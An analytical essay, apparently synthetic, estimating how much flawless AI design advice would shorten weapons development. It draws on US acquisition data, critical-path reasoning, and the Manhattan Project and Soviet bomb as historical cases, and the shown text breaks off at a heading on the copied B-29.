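# Whether superhuman design advice shortens weapons and technology development

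## The path from a design to a working capability

Before a weapon or other complex machine enters regular use, engineers design it, build prototypes and test them. Factories then prepare for production, and the people who will use the machine learn to operate and maintain it. A major American weapon now takes about twelve years to reach a first usable version. An AI that designed better than any human engineer could cut the design work to almost nothing, but the testing, factory preparation and training would remain. The time saved would depend on how much of the twelve years is spent working out what to build.

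### What a flawless design includes

Design advice means complete, correct instructions for what to build and how to build it, given by an AI that takes no action itself. *Thinking inside the box*, a journal article on how to control such systems, calls this kind of AI an oracle and defines it as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system that only produces text can still have substantial influence if people or software act on its output. They also distinguish recommending an action from executing it. In weapons work that separation adds time, because machinists, test crews and procurement officers have to carry out the advice at human speed.

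Suppose the advice is flawless. The drawings contain no errors, the chosen alloy bears the load, and a weapon built exactly to the instructions works. The instructions also cover manufacture, down to the furnace temperature. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that even a nearly omniscient AI would need laboratory measurements to keep its predictions tied to reality. Assuming flawless advice sets that objection aside, so any remaining delay cannot be due to errors in the design.

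But nobody has yet built the design or seen it work. On paper, a flawless design looks the same as one with a fatal mistake, so a government about to spend billions must either trust the oracle or run a test. Simulation doesn't avoid this choice, because engineers rely on a simulation only after validating its predictions against measurements of the real thing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) applies a similar standard. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) generally treats a technology as mature only once it reaches level 7 of a nine-level readiness scale, where a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, so even a perfect set of instructions would count as immature.

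Instructions also leave out tacit knowledge, the skill workers and engineers have but that drawings and documents do not contain. An experienced welder can tell from the look of the molten metal when to slow down. An oracle could answer a novice welder's questions all day, which should help, but the novice would still need practice.

A state can also ask for the wrong weapon, and a flawless design would not correct that mistake. Lavelle's example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Its range and altitude performance disappointed until pilots' reports led engineers to fit the Merlin engine. More recently, according to GAO, the US Army cancelled its M-10 Booker combat vehicle after more than seven years of development, as part of a drive to stop buying obsolete systems.

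### The stages

Work on a new cruise missile, for example, starts with a concept of what it must hit, from how far away, and roughly by what means. In detailed design, engineers set the dimensions and tolerances of every part and write the software. Technicians then build prototypes, largely by hand, and test crews try them on the bench, in wind tunnels and in flight. Something usually fails, so the engineers find the cause, change the design and build again. A build-test-fix cycle is one round of making a prototype, testing it and correcting what failed.

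Once the design stops changing, the factory needs tooling, meaning the machines, moulds and fixtures required to make the product in quantity. It also needs materials and parts from suppliers. For a missile, the castings, propellant, seekers and chips come from many firms, each with other orders to fill, and one late supplier can delay the whole missile. During ramp-up, production rises from the first units to the planned rate as workers learn the job and inspectors find recurring defects. Crews and mechanics train on the early units. The end point is a fielded capability, meaning a weapon in use in the numbers needed, with trained users and supplies.

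Design advice replaces all of the concept work and detailed design except the decision about what to ask for. It affects the later stages indirectly. Prototypes should fail less often, and manufacturers can know on the first day which moulds they will need, but they still have to make them.

Lavelle goes through much the same list and argues that skilled human thought is today the scarcest input at every step. Once thought becomes abundant, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, production lines and test ranges. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim near the start of the same essay that military innovation could speed up from "decades to mere weeks". Weeks might be enough to produce the drawings, but Lavelle never explains how a factory would retool in that time. The broader forecast that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade also depends on those factories.

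### How long American programmes take

The best public record of these delays covers what the Pentagon calls major defense acquisition programs, its costliest projects. GAO's assessment of July 2026 puts their average length at just over 12 years, from programme start to initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have received the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programmes that have reached this milestone took 132 months on average, and another 17 that have not are projected to take 149. The average for all 60 is about 137 months, or 11.4 years, so the 12-year figure reflects the projections for unfinished programmes more than the time finished ones took. GAO expects the figure to rise further, since several programmes have delayed interim tests and reviews without moving the final date. Shackelford, a retired Air Force general, writes in *From EMD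 to Milestone C and Beyond* (2021) that most senior officials have resigned themselves to programmes that arrive late and far over budget.

Initial capability is also much less than a fielded capability. Dwyer (2020), in *Understanding Acquisition Speed for the Defense Department's Costliest and Most Complex Programs*, notes that the usual measure of acquisition speed covers design, testing and low-rate production, but not how fast a programme then produces in quantity. For a war that needs thousands of missiles, twelve years therefore underestimates how long the peacetime path takes.

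The Pentagon's three checkpoints help show where the time goes. According to the Congressional Research Service, Milestone A starts work on maturing the technology and reducing risk, Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C starts production and deployment. In *Schedule Analytics*, Manring and Fugate (2016) collected the dates on which 80 major programmes, running from the 1990s onward, passed these checkpoints.

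| Stage | Average (months) | Middle half of programmes (months) | Full range (months) | Programmes with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone A to B: maturing the technology | 43 | 28–57 | 10–81 | 15 |
| Milestone B to C: engineering development | 68 | 43–76 | 11–234 | 41 |
| Milestone C to initial capability | 42 | 27–46 | 2–146 | 30 |

The averages add up to 153 months, or 12.75 years. This total combines figures from different sets of programmes, and only 15 programmes supplied the figure for the earliest stage. Programmes also varied widely, with one spending 19.5 years in engineering development alone. The table doesn't show how much time went to pure design, because the 68-month average for engineering development covers detailed design, prototypes and much of the testing together.

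Programmes that skip engineering development are better evidence. Antón (2026), in *Recent Improvements in Acquisition Speed to Initial Operational Capability*, found 17 that began at Milestone C because they used relatively mature technology. They still took an average of 3.5 years to reach initial capability, which matches the 42 months in the last row of the table. The two figures are not fully independent, though, because both studies draw on the Pentagon's own programme reports. These are also fairly easy cases, because programmes that begin at Milestone C are often upgrades or variants of an existing system, as Dwyer notes, so their factories and crews start with experience that a new weapon would lack. Three and a half years is a fair first guess at how long the remaining work takes at peacetime pace once the development problem is solved.

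Antón also reports that programmes have become faster. Counting from Milestone B, those begun since 2010 took 5.6 years, against 8.7 for older ones. Most of the gap between these figures and GAO's twelve years probably comes from starting the count later. But the improvement is doubtful, because the data stop in April 2025 and leave out every programme that had not yet reached initial capability. A programme begun in 2016 that will take twelve years is therefore missing, while equally slow older programmes are included. Antón rightly cautions that the numbers are small (18 recent programmes) and that the mix of weapons may have changed, but the missing programmes seem the bigger problem.

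Some of the delay certainly comes from ignorance that an oracle could remedy. The US Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design instability, and GAO lists immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results among the reasons programmes give for running late. Of 40 programmes that entered a fast-track route between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, and many of them struggled to finish in time. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. A correct design would have prevented many of the frigate's problems, but it would not have provided the F-15EX's other advantages, a long line of earlier F-15s and people who knew how to build them.

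These schedules come from peacetime, and a crash programme, which spends heavily to finish as early as possible and often pursues several approaches at once, can be faster. It is less clear whether spending more speeds up ordinary programmes. Manring and Fugate report that programmes which put a larger share of their budget into research, development and testing got through engineering development faster. But only two programmes are in their highest-share group, and the middle group's median (67 months) is longer than the lowest group's (61). Dwyer, using data on more than 200 programmes going back to the early 1960s, concludes that major programmes "may have a speed limit" and that the Pentagon may have to build simpler weapons if it wants them sooner.

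### The critical path

Some steps in a project happen in parallel, so its total length depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. Shortening a step outside that chain saves no time. For example, a missile's engine may take 20 months to develop and its seeker, started at the same time, 12 months, with final assembly needing both. Finishing the seeker in a week would not change the delivery date. Finishing the engine in a week would bring delivery forward by only 8 months, because assembly would still have to wait for the seeker.

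The same reasoning puts a ceiling on what design advice can do by itself. Let a project take total time T, and let design take a share d of it, all on the critical path. With design time gone, (1 − d)T remains, and the project runs faster by a factor of

T / ((1 − d)T) = 1/(1 − d).

If design takes up one fifth of the schedule (d = 1/5), removing it makes a project at most 1.25 times faster. If design takes up half, the ceiling is 2 times, and a tenfold speedup would require design to take up nine tenths. Computer engineers know the formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster. A better oracle does not raise the ceiling if the other steps stay the same.

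Manring and Fugate's averages give rough bounds on how much design advice could speed up a programme. If it eliminated only the technology stage, it would save 43 of the 153 months and make the programme 1.4 times faster. If it eliminated everything before Milestone C, 42 months would remain and the programme would be 3.6 times faster. The second estimate is generous, because the 111 months removed include building and testing prototypes, which an oracle cannot do. A larger speedup would also require shortening production and operational testing.

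### A programme of 144 months

The conclusion depends mostly on the condition "as long as the other steps stay as they are", as an invented example shows. Suppose a weapon takes 144 months, close to GAO's average, with the steps running one after another: 30 months of design, four build-test-fix cycles of 15 months each, 24 months of tooling and 30 months of ramp-up. The split between steps is an assumption.

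| Schedule | Calculation (months) | Total (months) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 30 + 60 + 24 + 30 | 144 | 1 |
| No design time | 60 + 24 + 30 | 114 | 1.26 |
| No design time, one cycle | 15 + 24 + 30 | 69 | 2.1 |
| No design time, one cycle, tooling from the first day | 24 + 30 | 54 | 2.7 |

Removing the design time saves 30 months. Cutting four cycles to one saves another 45, and starting the tooling immediately saves 15 more, because the prototype's 15 months now run alongside the factory's 24. So two thirds of the gain comes from the oracle's design being right the first time, which allows fewer cycles and earlier tooling, and one third comes from faster design.

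Each of the larger time savings depends on something besides the design. A single cycle is enough only if the earlier failures came from design errors. A perfect design doesn't prevent failures caused by a bad weld or an impure batch of propellant, and a second cycle lengthens the third schedule from 69 months to 84.

Ordering tooling on the first day requires trust, because the state must pay for moulds and machines before any prototype has worked. If the test at month 15 revealed a fault that made all the tooling useless, the factory would start again and finish at month 69, provided the correction held. A cautious state that hit the same fault and waited for a successful second test before ordering tooling would finish at month 84. In this example the gamble risks money but very little time, which is why crash programmes take similar gambles without any oracle. Overlapping tooling with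 the tests would shorten even the original programme to 120 months if the tooling survived four rounds of design changes, which is doubtful. Flawless advice would make those changes unnecessary.

In the fastest schedule, the critical path consists only of tooling and ramp-up. Testing is no longer on it and has nine months of slack. A state that trusted its oracle completely and skipped the prototype would still wait 54 months, and only faster factories would shorten that wait further.

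### From time saved to a lead

Cutting development from twelve years to four and a half may not give a state a long lead, because its rivals can respond in the meantime. Follower lag is the time between one state's first demonstration of a technology and a rival's. In some historical cases, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the fastest schedule above, the prototype works at month 15 and production reaches its planned rate at month 54, which leaves 39 months in which a rival that learns of the test can respond. A rival three years behind would demonstrate its own version before the leader's factory was running at full rate. The rival would still have to increase its own production, so the leader might have a period of real superiority, the length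 of which would depend on both sides' factories.

Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. People disagree about whether AI could give anyone such a lead, and most military leads fall far short of it.

The historical cases, from the Manhattan Project to drones in Ukraine, bear on two questions. The first is how much of the time before a working capability was spent working out what to build, and how much was spent on materials, tests, tooling and production. The second is whether a side that developed a capability first had a large enough lead to be decisive before its rivals caught up.

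## The Manhattan Project and the cost of dead ends

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It grew out of the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, by two German chemists just before Christmas 1938. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico, came 79 months later, on 16 July 1945. For much of that time nobody knew whether a bomb was possible or how best to make the material for it, and flawless design advice could have answered both questions. But the project also had to build enormous plants, and at its peak in 1944 it employed about 125,000 people.

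*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy, gives dates that divide the 79 months roughly as follows.

| Period | Months | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 to July 1941 | 31 | Doubt about whether a bomb was possible in time for the war |
| July 1941 to December 1942 | 17 | Choosing how to make the material and winning full approval |
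| December 1942 to July 1945 | 31 | Building plants, producing uranium and plutonium, designing the bombs |

The table has no separate row for wrong approaches because the project ran them alongside better ones. They cost money from the start but delayed the project only when they held up work on the critical path.

### Doubt about whether a bomb was possible

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, an isotope (variety) that makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. This made nuclear power look possible, but a bomb needed fast neutrons, because a slow reaction would blow the metal apart before much of it had split. Nobody had enough purified uranium-235 to test whether fast neutrons would work, and it was hard to raise money to purify more without knowing the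 answer.

President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, and its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who later built the first reactor, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. As late as May 1941, reviewers for the National Academy of Sciences expected no bomb before 1945 and considered only slow neutrons.

Two months later Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, received a draft report from Britain's MAUD Committee. It concluded that a bomb using fast neutrons would work and could be ready in about two years. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), the head of the Uranium Committee had filed away a copy without showing it to the American scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to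 find out why nobody had responded. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks that without this British push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

The MAUD report was the closest thing to design advice that the Americans received. It contained specific plans, from experts Bush trusted, for a weapon that nobody had built. But the plans were flawed. The committee recommended a single production method and dismissed plutonium, which later fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. It also expected a plant for ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but Ord estimates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much.

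The report changed American policy anyway, mainly because it persuaded Bush that a bomb could be built in time to matter. Ord calls the feasibility of a bomb "a single bit of information" and ranks it among the most important atomic secrets, because governments hesitated to commit huge sums to something that might take decades. Credible confirmation that a bomb was feasible would therefore have provided much of the value of a perfect plan in 1939, even without the drawings.

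Acting on the advice still took time. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to move quickly but not to go beyond research and development. Roosevelt did not approve the full-scale plants until 28 December 1942, 17 months after Bush saw the British draft and a year after the United States entered the war.

### Several routes to the same material

A bomb could use either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the much more common uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two using a mass difference of about one percent. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, and chemists can then extract it, but in 1942 they had only microscopic amounts.

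There were three leading ways to separate uranium. Gaseous diffusion forces uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross more easily. The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which deflects the lighter ones further. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outward.

*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes James Conant's argument for pursuing every method of producing fissile material. Conant, the president of Harvard and Vannevar Bush's adviser, wrote in May 1942 that the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays might make some of them six months or a year slower than others. If the project dropped some of them, "one may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Later that month the programme's leaders recommended taking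 the plutonium reactor and all three uranium separation methods towards full production.

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the project in September 1942, soon learned how little anyone could plan. Scientists in Chicago told him that their estimate of the material needed for one bomb was correct to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

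The project cancelled the centrifuge in November 1942, after vibration had repeatedly broken the parts of a trial model. Only that design was a dead end. According to Ord, small teams made centrifuges work after the war with fairly minor changes, all based on existing engineering, and the result was about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The wartime engineers had settled too early on a basic design and then adjusted its details. Trying several methods in parallel didn't prevent that mistake, because a trial only compares designs that people have thought of. An oracle could have corrected it, but American industry would still have had to make thousands of machines to tolerances it had never met.

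Another method, thermal diffusion, separates uranium isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one. The Uranium Committee decided in 1940 that it was not worth pursuing, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept developing it for the Navy. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 separating columns. By the spring of 1945 uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant. Lenfle argues that the project succeeded by combining methods that had each disappointed on their own, and that earlier writers on parallel development missed this because they pictured a race with one winner.

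A perfect plan would have combined the uranium enrichment methods from the start. It's unclear how much time that would have saved, because the thermal diffusion plant took its steam from the gaseous diffusion plant's power station, which was only nearing completion in 1944.

### Plants without pilot plants

Engineers normally try a new process in a small pilot plant before they build the full-size one. To save time, the project's leaders skipped that stage for both uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Workers broke ground for the electromagnetic plant in February 1943, and its first production unit failed that autumn. Tanks leaked, welds gave way, operators made mistakes, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted the magnet coils. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Some of the trouble came from design, and engineers had to redesign the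 second-stage equipment completely, but even a flawless design would not have given the welders and operators any practice.

Gaseous diffusion suffered more from missing knowledge. Work on its main building began in September 1943, before anyone had made a satisfactory barrier, and the barrier was still in doubt in the summer of 1944. Of all the plants, the gaseous diffusion plant would probably have gained the most from superhuman design advice.

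The plants also needed resources that no design could supply. The electromagnetic plant's magnets required so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using one seventh of the electricity produced in the United States.

The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Operators started the first one just after midnight on 27 September 1944. Its power began to fall about three hours later, and by the following evening it had stopped. It restarted the next morning, then lost power again. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. The xenon built up until it stopped the chain reaction, which recovered as the xenon decayed.

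DuPont had installed many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists complained that the company was too cautious. Loading uranium into these tubes raised the power enough to overcome the xenon, and the reactor discharged its first irradiated fuel on Christmas Day. The shutdown therefore delayed the work by at most three months, and probably less, since the fuel had to spend part of that time in the reactor anyway. Without the extra tubes, DuPont would probably have had to rebuild a reactor that had taken about seven months to assemble.

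The dead end at Los Alamos was the plutonium gun, a bomb that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. The first samples from a reactor contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope that gives off neutrons spontaneously. The neutrons would have started the chain reaction before the two pieces came together, and the bomb would have fizzled. On 17 July 1944 the laboratory abandoned the gun design for plutonium but kept it for uranium. It moved most of its staff to implosion, in which ordinary explosives compress the plutonium. A small group had been studying implosion as a back-up since 1943.

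The failure of the plutonium gun probably caused little delay. Los Alamos had approved an implosion design by March 1945, but plutonium began to arrive in quantity only in May, and a working gun would have had to wait for it too. At most, the failure delayed the bomb by the two and a half months between May and the Trinity test. The uranium bomb also had to wait for its material, because Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945 but Oak Ridge needed until the summer to supply enough uranium.

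Ord puts total spending at $1.83 billion up to August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 dollars. Most of it went to the plants, with 60% spent at Oak Ridge and 20% at Hanford. Scientific work made up about 8%, with 4% spent at Los Alamos and 4% on research and development elsewhere. Yet 48 of the 79 months had passed before Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. Ord distinguishes "insight", the sudden progress that talented people can make, from "grind", the steady progress that money and labour can buy, and warns that costs understate how hard the insight was. The schedule supports his warning, because lack of knowledge accounted for a far larger share of the time than of the money.

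### What uncertainty costs

The Manhattan Project became a standard example for economists studying research under uncertainty. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation study, Richard Nelson (1959) recommended parallel development when the advance sought is large, when the best alternative is unclear, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The project met the first two conditions but did not meet the third, because it built full-size factories to pursue its alternatives.

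Nelson published a worked example in 1961, which Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, sets out in full. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months and reveals whether its design is good or poor. A good design, which has a probability of 0.4, needs another 20 months and $50 million to finish. A poor one needs another 50 months and $100 million. With a single prototype, the expected time is

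20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58 months.

If the air force builds n prototypes at once, the chance that all of them are poor is 0.6ⁿ, and the formulas simplify to

expected time = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months

expected cost = 50 + 10n + 50 × 0.6ⁿ million dollars.

The term 30 × 0.6ⁿ is the delay caused by not knowing which design is good. If the air force knew a good design in advance and still built a prototype of it, the project would take 40 months and cost $60 million.

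| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Months that certainty would save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 25.7 |
| One prototype | 90 | 58 | 18 |
| Two at once | 88 | 50.8 | 10.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 6.5 |
| Five at once | 103.9 | 42.3 | 2.3 |
| Good design known in advance | 60 | 40 | – |

Building two prototypes takes less time and money than building one, because the air force can often avoid finishing a poor design. If each month of delay costs $1 million, it is best to build three at once. Scherer added the strategy in the top row, which Nelson had left out. The air force tries designs one at a time and stops when it finds a good one, which is cheaper than any of the parallel strategies but slower.

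The last column matters most for an oracle. Knowing the right design in advance saves 18 months for an air force that would otherwise bet on one design, but barely two months for one that can afford to develop five at once. Between the two cases, the money saved rises from $30 million to about $44 million. A rich programme in a hurry already avoids most of the delay by pursuing several designs at once, so an oracle would mainly save it money. No prototype in the example can turn out better than "good", so the example leaves out the possibility that an oracle might supply a design better than any under test, as it could have done with the centrifuge.

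### A perfect plan in 1942 or 1939

Hanford is the best basis for estimating how much work would have remained with perfect advice, because its reactors made the plutonium for the Trinity test. Suppose a flawless plan had arrived on 1 July 1942 and the government had acted on it immediately. The plan would have eliminated the debate over methods, the long argument over whether to cool the reactors with helium or water, the crisis over the gaseous diffusion barrier, the failed plutonium gun design and the unexpected xenon poisoning of the reactor. The government would still have had to buy land, recruit workers, build the reactors, irradiate the uranium and extract the plutonium.

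The Army opened its Hanford office on 22 February 1943, almost 29 months before Trinity. A more generous estimate starts on 27 August 1943, when workers broke ground for the first reactor's water plant, and subtracts three months for the xenon shutdown, which leaves about 20 months. If the plan had arrived in July 1942 and the project had then taken 20 to 29 months, the test would have come between about March and late November 1944, roughly 8 to 16 months before the real one. The project would have run about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast from that point.

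The 20-month figure is probably too optimistic, since the Army needed some of the six months before groundbreaking to buy land and recruit workers. But the lack of final blueprints helped halt work on Hanford's chemical plants in the summer of 1943, and a complete plan would have prevented that. The calculation also covers only plutonium. A good centrifuge might have made uranium the faster route, but no wartime plant provides a schedule to base an estimate on.

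Bush's forecast suggests that avoiding dead ends would have saved fairly little time. In December 1942 he told Roosevelt that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely any sooner. The Trinity test came 16 days after that period ended, despite all the trouble at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos. Either Bush had allowed for such trouble or the back-up methods and spare tubes prevented most of the delay it would have caused.

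A plan that arrived on 1 January 1939 would also have removed the years of doubt. Adding the same 20 to 29 months puts the test between September 1940 and mid-1941, four to five years early. This estimate is much weaker, because it assumes a country at peace would have spent as much as it did in the middle of the war. The government that granted $6,000 in 1940 would have had to commit nearly $2 billion, partly to produce an element that nobody had yet identified. An accurate price might have made the government harder to persuade, and the MAUD Committee's low cost estimate may have helped its case.

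A sceptical president could have asked for a demonstration first. The reactor that Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942 would have been a natural choice, but it contained 400 tons of graphite and 56 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and shortages of both had delayed it. The day before the reactor started, Groves told DuPont to begin design and construction without waiting for Fermi's result. A peacetime official in 1939 would probably not have done the same.

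Historians disagree about how much the early American effort mattered. In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to warn Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and the Uranium Committee followed. Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have come much earlier or later without the letter, and is not sure that the project needed the committee. Ord, by contrast, counts Szilard among the individuals who changed the shape of the project. Neither estimates how many months a better plan would have saved, and Wellerstein warns that history is too chaotic to predict the result of changing one variable.

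Ord also suggests that knowing more might have slowed the project. If scientists had foreseen the plutonium-240 problem early, they might have judged it too hard and abandoned plutonium, which worked very well in the end. A complete plan would avoid this danger because it would include implosion along with the warning, but partial advice might not. Soviet scientists received detailed American designs from spies but still did not test a bomb until 1949.

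## The Soviet bomb and the copied B-29 bomber

By the end of the Second World War, the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies, and three flyable B-29s, the most advanced American bombers. Both designs worked, so Soviet engineers largely knew what to build. The bomb still took four years. The copied bomber first flew after almost two years and entered regular service a year or two later. Neither case is quite the same as having design advice, because the spies' reports had gaps and the aircraft came without drawings.

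### What the spies supplied

The first important document, the MAUD report, went unused for a year. This British study had persuaded Vannevar Bush that a bomb was feasible, and a Soviet agent in London passed it on in October 1941. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), recorded by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the historian says nobody in Moscow acted on it because the German army was advancing on the city and because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the information was so good that it might be a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, after other intelligence arrived about German work. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, read the report that autumn and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

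The best material came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos. Fuchs reported that plutonium emits neutrons spontaneously, which had made the American plutonium gun design unworkable. Soviet scientists had no plutonium, so they could not have measured this themselves. In June 1945 Fuchs also described the implosion bomb in detail. Los Alamos had other spies, including Oscar Seborer, an engineer whose role historians described only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019). Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, decided to copy the American one because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

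The spies probably knew less about the production plants than about the bomb. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, noted that Fuchs's knowledge of production mostly concerned uranium-235. The committee could only speculate about how much other spies had revealed about the reactors that made plutonium. A complete set of instructions would have covered those reactors, so the Soviet case may understate what design advice could do.

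### Why Soviet scientists checked everything

Khariton's team could not be sure that Fuchs's description was reliable, so they checked all of it. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had led to the MAUD report, described this in a 1995 review of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books. Secrecy added to the work, because Kurchatov could not tell most of the scientists where the information came from and they had to derive the results again. Many believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem.

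A state with its own oracle could avoid that secrecy, but its officials would still have to decide whether to believe the advice. Beria didn't trust the scientists even when they showed him results. Holloway recounts that Beria once asked how anyone could know a piece of metal was plutonium. A physicist invited him to feel its warmth, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it.

The checking was worthwhile because some of the stolen ideas were wrong, and trusting them would have wasted time. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an early American concept for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. One Soviet group based its design on this information. A second group, which had not seen it, concluded that the design would fail. Andrei Sakharov, a young physicist in the second group, then proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

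### Uranium and reactors

Stalin turned the research project into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union didn't know then where it would get enough uranium. Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known supply. Soviet prospectors didn't find large deposits in eastern Germany until 1946. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or looking for it.

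A lucky find shows how much the uranium shortage mattered. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague tracked down 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Khariton told Holloway that Kurchatov later said this had saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor. Historians credit the spies with saving about as much time. However, the find brought the bomb forward by a year only if the rest of the bomb project would otherwise have had to wait that long for the reactor.

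The first Soviet reactor, a small experimental one in Moscow, started on 25 December 1946, four years after Fermi's. The first production reactor followed in the Urals in June 1948, and the first bomb test took place on 29 August 1949. Going from the first reactor to the first test took almost exactly as long as it had in the United States.

| Interval | United States (months) | Soviet Union (months) |
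|---|---|---|
| First reactor to first production reactor | 22 | 17.5 |
| First production reactor to first test | 9.5 | 14.5 |
| First reactor to first test | 31.5 | 32 |

The Soviet programme was faster up to the production reactor and slower afterwards. Holloway says that technical problems closed the production reactor for a year. The stoppage was probably shorter, because the dates would otherwise leave little more than two months to make the plutonium, extract it and build the bomb.

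Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, so the test that shocked Americans by coming so early was about two years late by Soviet plans. The second route, enriching uranium, took even longer and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If it had worked earlier, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb.

### How much time espionage saved

Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviets are between one and two years, but few include an explanation of how they were made. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the saving at 18 months or more. It argued that the Americans had built three kinds of uranium plant before finding that gaseous diffusion was much the best, and that Fuchs had let the Soviets avoid such false leads. It also said that the American programme would probably have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951 if the United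 States had known early in the war what Soviet spies had learned by the end of 1945.

The uranium argument is weak for the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, because it used plutonium. Knowing the best way to enrich uranium didn't help with that test, and according to Holloway the Soviets pursued every route anyway. The reverse case is better because it concerns how much the knowledge would have helped people who lacked it, but the committee gave no schedule to support the figure. For comparison, a perfect plan in July 1942 would have brought the Trinity test forward by perhaps 8 to 16 months.

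Later estimates are similar. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, says intelligence saved "a year or two". The Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years "according to some estimates". Holloway believes it was months or even years, according to a profile by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The profile also quotes a wartime letter in which Kurchatov wrote that espionage had let the project bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". These sources may all be repeating the same few judgments, so their agreement isn't strong evidence.

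Participants had reasons to argue for higher or lower figures. In *The Khariton version* (1993), Khariton and Smirnov deny that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the bomb, and suggest that some former secret service members had exaggerated their part. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), Shamberg also objects to accounts that credit spies with creating the bomb, and points to the strength of Soviet nuclear physics before the war.

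Fuchs's warning about plutonium offers one way to check the estimates. Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb a year after abandoning the plutonium gun. Without the warning, Soviet designers might have lost up to a year when they discovered the same problem. But they might have lost no time, because the experimental reactor could have supplied small samples of plutonium from 1947, long before there was enough for a bomb.

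American forecasts provide another rough check on how much time espionage saved, because they didn't account for it. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted that another country could build a bomb in five years, or by about 1951. The Soviet test came two years earlier, which would fit the highest estimates. But Gordin thinks the forecasters mainly failed to allow for Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to prioritize the bomb. General Groves, for example, told the Senate in 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years.

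If the spies saved one to two years, the crash programme would have taken 60 to 72 months without them instead of 48, so the stolen information made it 1.25 to 1.5 times faster. These figures leave out what the Soviets learned from Hiroshima, which proved that a bomb was possible. In May 1945, when they already had most of the stolen information, Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only a modest expansion of the laboratory work. Three months later, after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority. The public proof seems to have done more than the secret reports to get the programme its money and workers.

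### Copying the B-29

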